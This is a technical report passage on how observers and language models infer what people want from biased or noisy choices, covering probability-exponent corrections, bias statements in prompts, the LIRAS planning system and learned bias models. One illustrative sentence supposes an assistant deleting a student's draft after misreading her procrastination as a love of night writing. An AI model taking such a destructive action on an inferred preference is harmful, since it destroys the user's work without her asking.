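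Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then built a series of assumed models by mixing this program with a near-optimal pilot. The larger the imitation's share, the more accurately the observer inferred where the player was trying to land. This is encouraging, but each step in the series moved the assumed model directly toward the imitation of the players, and the observer had only one number to infer. A correction to a language model might fix how much noise it assumes in people's choices but not how far ahead it assumes they plan.

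### When biased people are easier to read

A person's biased choices can still reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated agents that were noisy, short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident of their control over chance, or biased in several other ways. The agents acted in 20 small random environments, where their reward was one of 64 possibilities. An observer that knew exactly how the agent chose watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward. For every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, some strength of the bias let the observer infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational agent.

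A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A car had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much it cared about speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever set it had, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing. A driver that planned three steps ahead merged in the same way unless it cared a great deal about speed, in which case it went off the road to overtake. Four equally likely possibilities give the right one a probability of 25% at the start. After watching the far-sighted driver, the observer still gave it about 25%, but after watching the short-sighted one, it gave about 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log loss.)

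The benefit depends on the observer knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume the Boltzmann rule for every agent, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The berry-picker misled the rationalist observer in the same way. Part of the error in the random environments may come from the assumed β of 10, because an observer that expects few mistakes draws strong conclusions from each choice.

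In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the observer to do better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also helped to assume heavy discounting when the agent really had a short horizon, or the reverse. So a correction can be worth making even if it captures the bias only roughly.

### Raising the probabilities to a power

The simplest correction changes only the noise level. It raises the language model's probability for each action to a power k, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

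P′(a) = P(a)^k / Σ P(a′)^k

If the original probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, raising exp(β · Q) to the power k gives exp(kβ · Q), so the corrected probabilities follow the same rule with kβ in place of β. In the running example, β has to fall from 1 to 0.25, so k is 0.25. The 88% becomes 62%, and the odds after three matching picks fall from about 394 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. For one-word answers, this is the same as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 4.

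The calculation must treat different wordings of one action as a single action. Suppose the language model gives the better option 88% under one wording and splits the other 12% equally among three wordings of the worse option. Applying an exponent of 0.25 to each wording separately leaves the better option with only 42%. Adding up the probabilities for each action first gives the correct 62%. The correction also needs probabilities for the actions the person didn't take, and a system that scores only the observed action doesn't collect them.

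No positive exponent can change which action is most likely, so the correction can't repair a wrong horizon. If the language model assumes full planning, it gives a 99.9% probability that the berry-picker will walk to the orchard. An exponent of 0.25 lowers this only to 85%, even though the berry-picker in fact stays where it is. The first choice of berries now favors the wrong conclusion by 4.2 to 1 instead of 967 to 1, but five such choices together favor it by about 1,300 to 1.

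Leaving out a bias causes the same problem. In the earlier choice between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 25, lowering k can raise the predicted share of gamblers from 38% towards 50%, but never to the 88% expected of people who treat 10% as if it were 20%.

One exponent may not be enough even to correct for noise alone. Suppose that a language model's β is 1 for gains and 0.1 for losses, while people's is 0.25 for both. The correction then needs an exponent of 0.25 for gains and 2.5 for losses. The auditor can check for this by fitting the exponent, k, separately to gains and losses, small and large stakes, and short and long delays. If the exponents differ by more than their margins of error, the language model's assumptions differ from people's in something other than noise.

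### Stating the bias in the prompt

Changing the prompt can reverse a prediction, unlike adjusting an exponent. For example, telling a language model that the berry-picker considers only four steps ahead could change its answer from the orchard to the berries. But the size of the change is hard to control. A general request for biased answers made some of GPT-4.1's framing effects several times larger than people's.

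An auditor can test a description of how the bias works more easily than a request to be biased. After adding the sentence about four steps, the auditor can move the orchard to within three steps of the agent. A language model that uses the sentence as intended should then predict that the agent walks to the orchard. If it still predicts that the agent will go for the berries, it has treated the short horizon as a preference for berries.

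The auditor can also vary the number in the sentence. In the gamble, with a β of 1, a person who treats a 10% chance as 12% should be indifferent, one who treats it as 15% should gamble 68% of the time, and one who treats it as 20% should gamble 88% of the time. If the language model predicts about 90% for all three, it is responding to the mention of a bias and ignoring its strength. Small models may fail this test simply because they make little use of information in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B, for example, barely improved its flight recommendations when Qiu and colleagues told it what the traveller wanted.

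An auditor can combine a statement in the prompt with an exponent, k. The auditor first finds wording that gets the direction of people's choices right, then fits k to any remaining difference in noise.

### Leaving the choice to an explicit planner

A third repair uses the language model only to describe the situation, and a planning program works out how likely each action is. An early system of this kind, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, works from text. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to pictures with a system called LIRAS.

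LIRAS starts from a written description of a small grid world and images of an agent moving through it. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes a program that defines the objects and what each action does. It then writes a settings file that lists the agent's possible goals, the possible costs of each action, and what the agent can see. It also reads the position of every object from the images. A separate program calculates the shortest path to each goal, converts the costs into action probabilities by the Boltzmann rule, and updates the probabilities of the possible goals, beliefs and costs by Bayes' rule.

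The table compares correlations with people's judgments in two tasks. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages. In the third row, the language model wrote the same program and settings but drew the conclusions itself.

| System | Food truck: beliefs | Food truck: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
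|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS without the inference program | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Gemini's description of the scene was good enough for the inference program to use, but Gemini couldn't reason well from it. This supports dividing the work between the model and the program, at least for a small model from 2025. LIRAS had a smaller advantage over o3 in five versions of a game with keys, doors and gems. It scored between 0.74 and 0.79, and o3 matched or slightly beat it in two versions. When one key could open several doors, o3 scored 0.52 and LIRAS scored 0.75.

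The main advantage for an auditor is that the noise level is now a number in a file. The settings prompt includes the question "How rational is the agent?" and a default temperature of 1, which means a β of 1. Anyone can read this value, replace it or fit it to data. But the language model also writes the costs, and β can't be interpreted without them. If a step costs 1 point, a detour of two extra steps is 7.4 times less likely than the direct path. If the language model sets the cost of a step at 2 points, the same detour is 55 times less likely at the same temperature. An auditor should therefore fix the costs before fitting the temperature.

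The settings allow for false beliefs, because the agent may not see everything, but not for a limited horizon or a distorted view of probability. Someone would have to change the planner to represent the berry-picker. That is at least possible, whereas a language model has no line of code that sets the horizon it assumes. LIRAS is also limited to grid-like worlds with clearly stated rules, and Ying and colleagues say it can't yet handle competition between agents well.

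Another limit is that LIRAS is scored against what people infer, because the questions have no agreed correct answer. If people overestimate how rational others are, a system that agrees with them perfectly will make the same mistake.

### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that puts this down to a love of immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Someone who doesn't know which bias people have can instead try to learn it from their behaviour.

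One experiment used simulated agents in grid worlds. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some planned around them, some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The learning algorithm trained a neural network to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce new behaviour.

Different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour, so the learner needed an extra assumption. One version was given the agent's true reward in some tasks, and the other assumed that the agent was close to optimal. Both also assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar situations.

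Learning how the agent planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but Shah and colleagues found that the harm from the neural network's planning errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a network on many tasks with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. With enough data, and if people behave the same way in training and in use, its estimate approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. In the running example, someone who picks the first option three times has an 81% chance of valuing it at 10 and a 19% chance of valuing it at 8. The network would learn to estimate its value at about 9.6 without anyone choosing a β.

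In one of Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a hidden target. The demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the target, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the reward inferred from these demonstrations covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Three standard methods that copy the demonstrator made no progress. On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the new method matched or beat the older one for every type of demonstrator.

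In the robot tests, the method handled systematic errors better than heavy random ones. The network could learn to undo a consistent mistake, such as always reaching for the mirror image of the target's position, but training cannot recover information that noise has removed.

The requirement that behaviour stay the same is a serious restriction. Every demonstrator in these tests was a program. A network trained on simulated agents with a β of 1 would learn that value and be as overconfident about real people as the language model in the running example.

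### What has to come from real people

Simulated agents can confirm that a correction works as designed. For example, after an auditor applies an exponent of 0.25, a fit to the corrected probabilities should return a β of 0.25. But the agents can't show that 0.25 is right for people. The auditor knows the agents' noise levels, horizons and biases only because someone chose them.

Estimating the exponent β takes the least human data. If people took an option worth 10 over one worth 8 in 62% of a thousand choices, that would place β between about 0.18 and 0.31. If β is the same for larger differences, people would take the better of two options 10 points apart about 92% of the time, and a thousand such choices would narrow the range to between 0.23 and 0.27. These estimates apply to the kind of choice people made, so an exponent fitted to gambles may be wrong for choices between restaurants.

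Stating a bias in the prompt also requires human data. Published experiments can suggest which bias to describe, but the auditor needs people's choices on the questions at hand to decide how strong to say it is. In LIRAS, the temperature should come from people's actions rather than observers' ratings, because the ratings that Baker and colleagues collected implied a different β in each experiment, so they depend on more than how the agents behave.

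Learning the bias from scratch requires the most data. Schwarzer and colleagues' main setup used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, which is easy for a program but a lot of work for human volunteers. The researchers also have to know what each volunteer wanted. Chan and colleagues point out that if researchers infer people's rewards using a wrong theory of their biases, the data will contain the same mistake. Tasks with an obvious goal, such as driving a car without hitting anything, reduce this risk.

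Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a small budget for human data should go first to finding out which biases people have in the intended setting, because getting the type of bias wrong was usually worse than getting its strength wrong.
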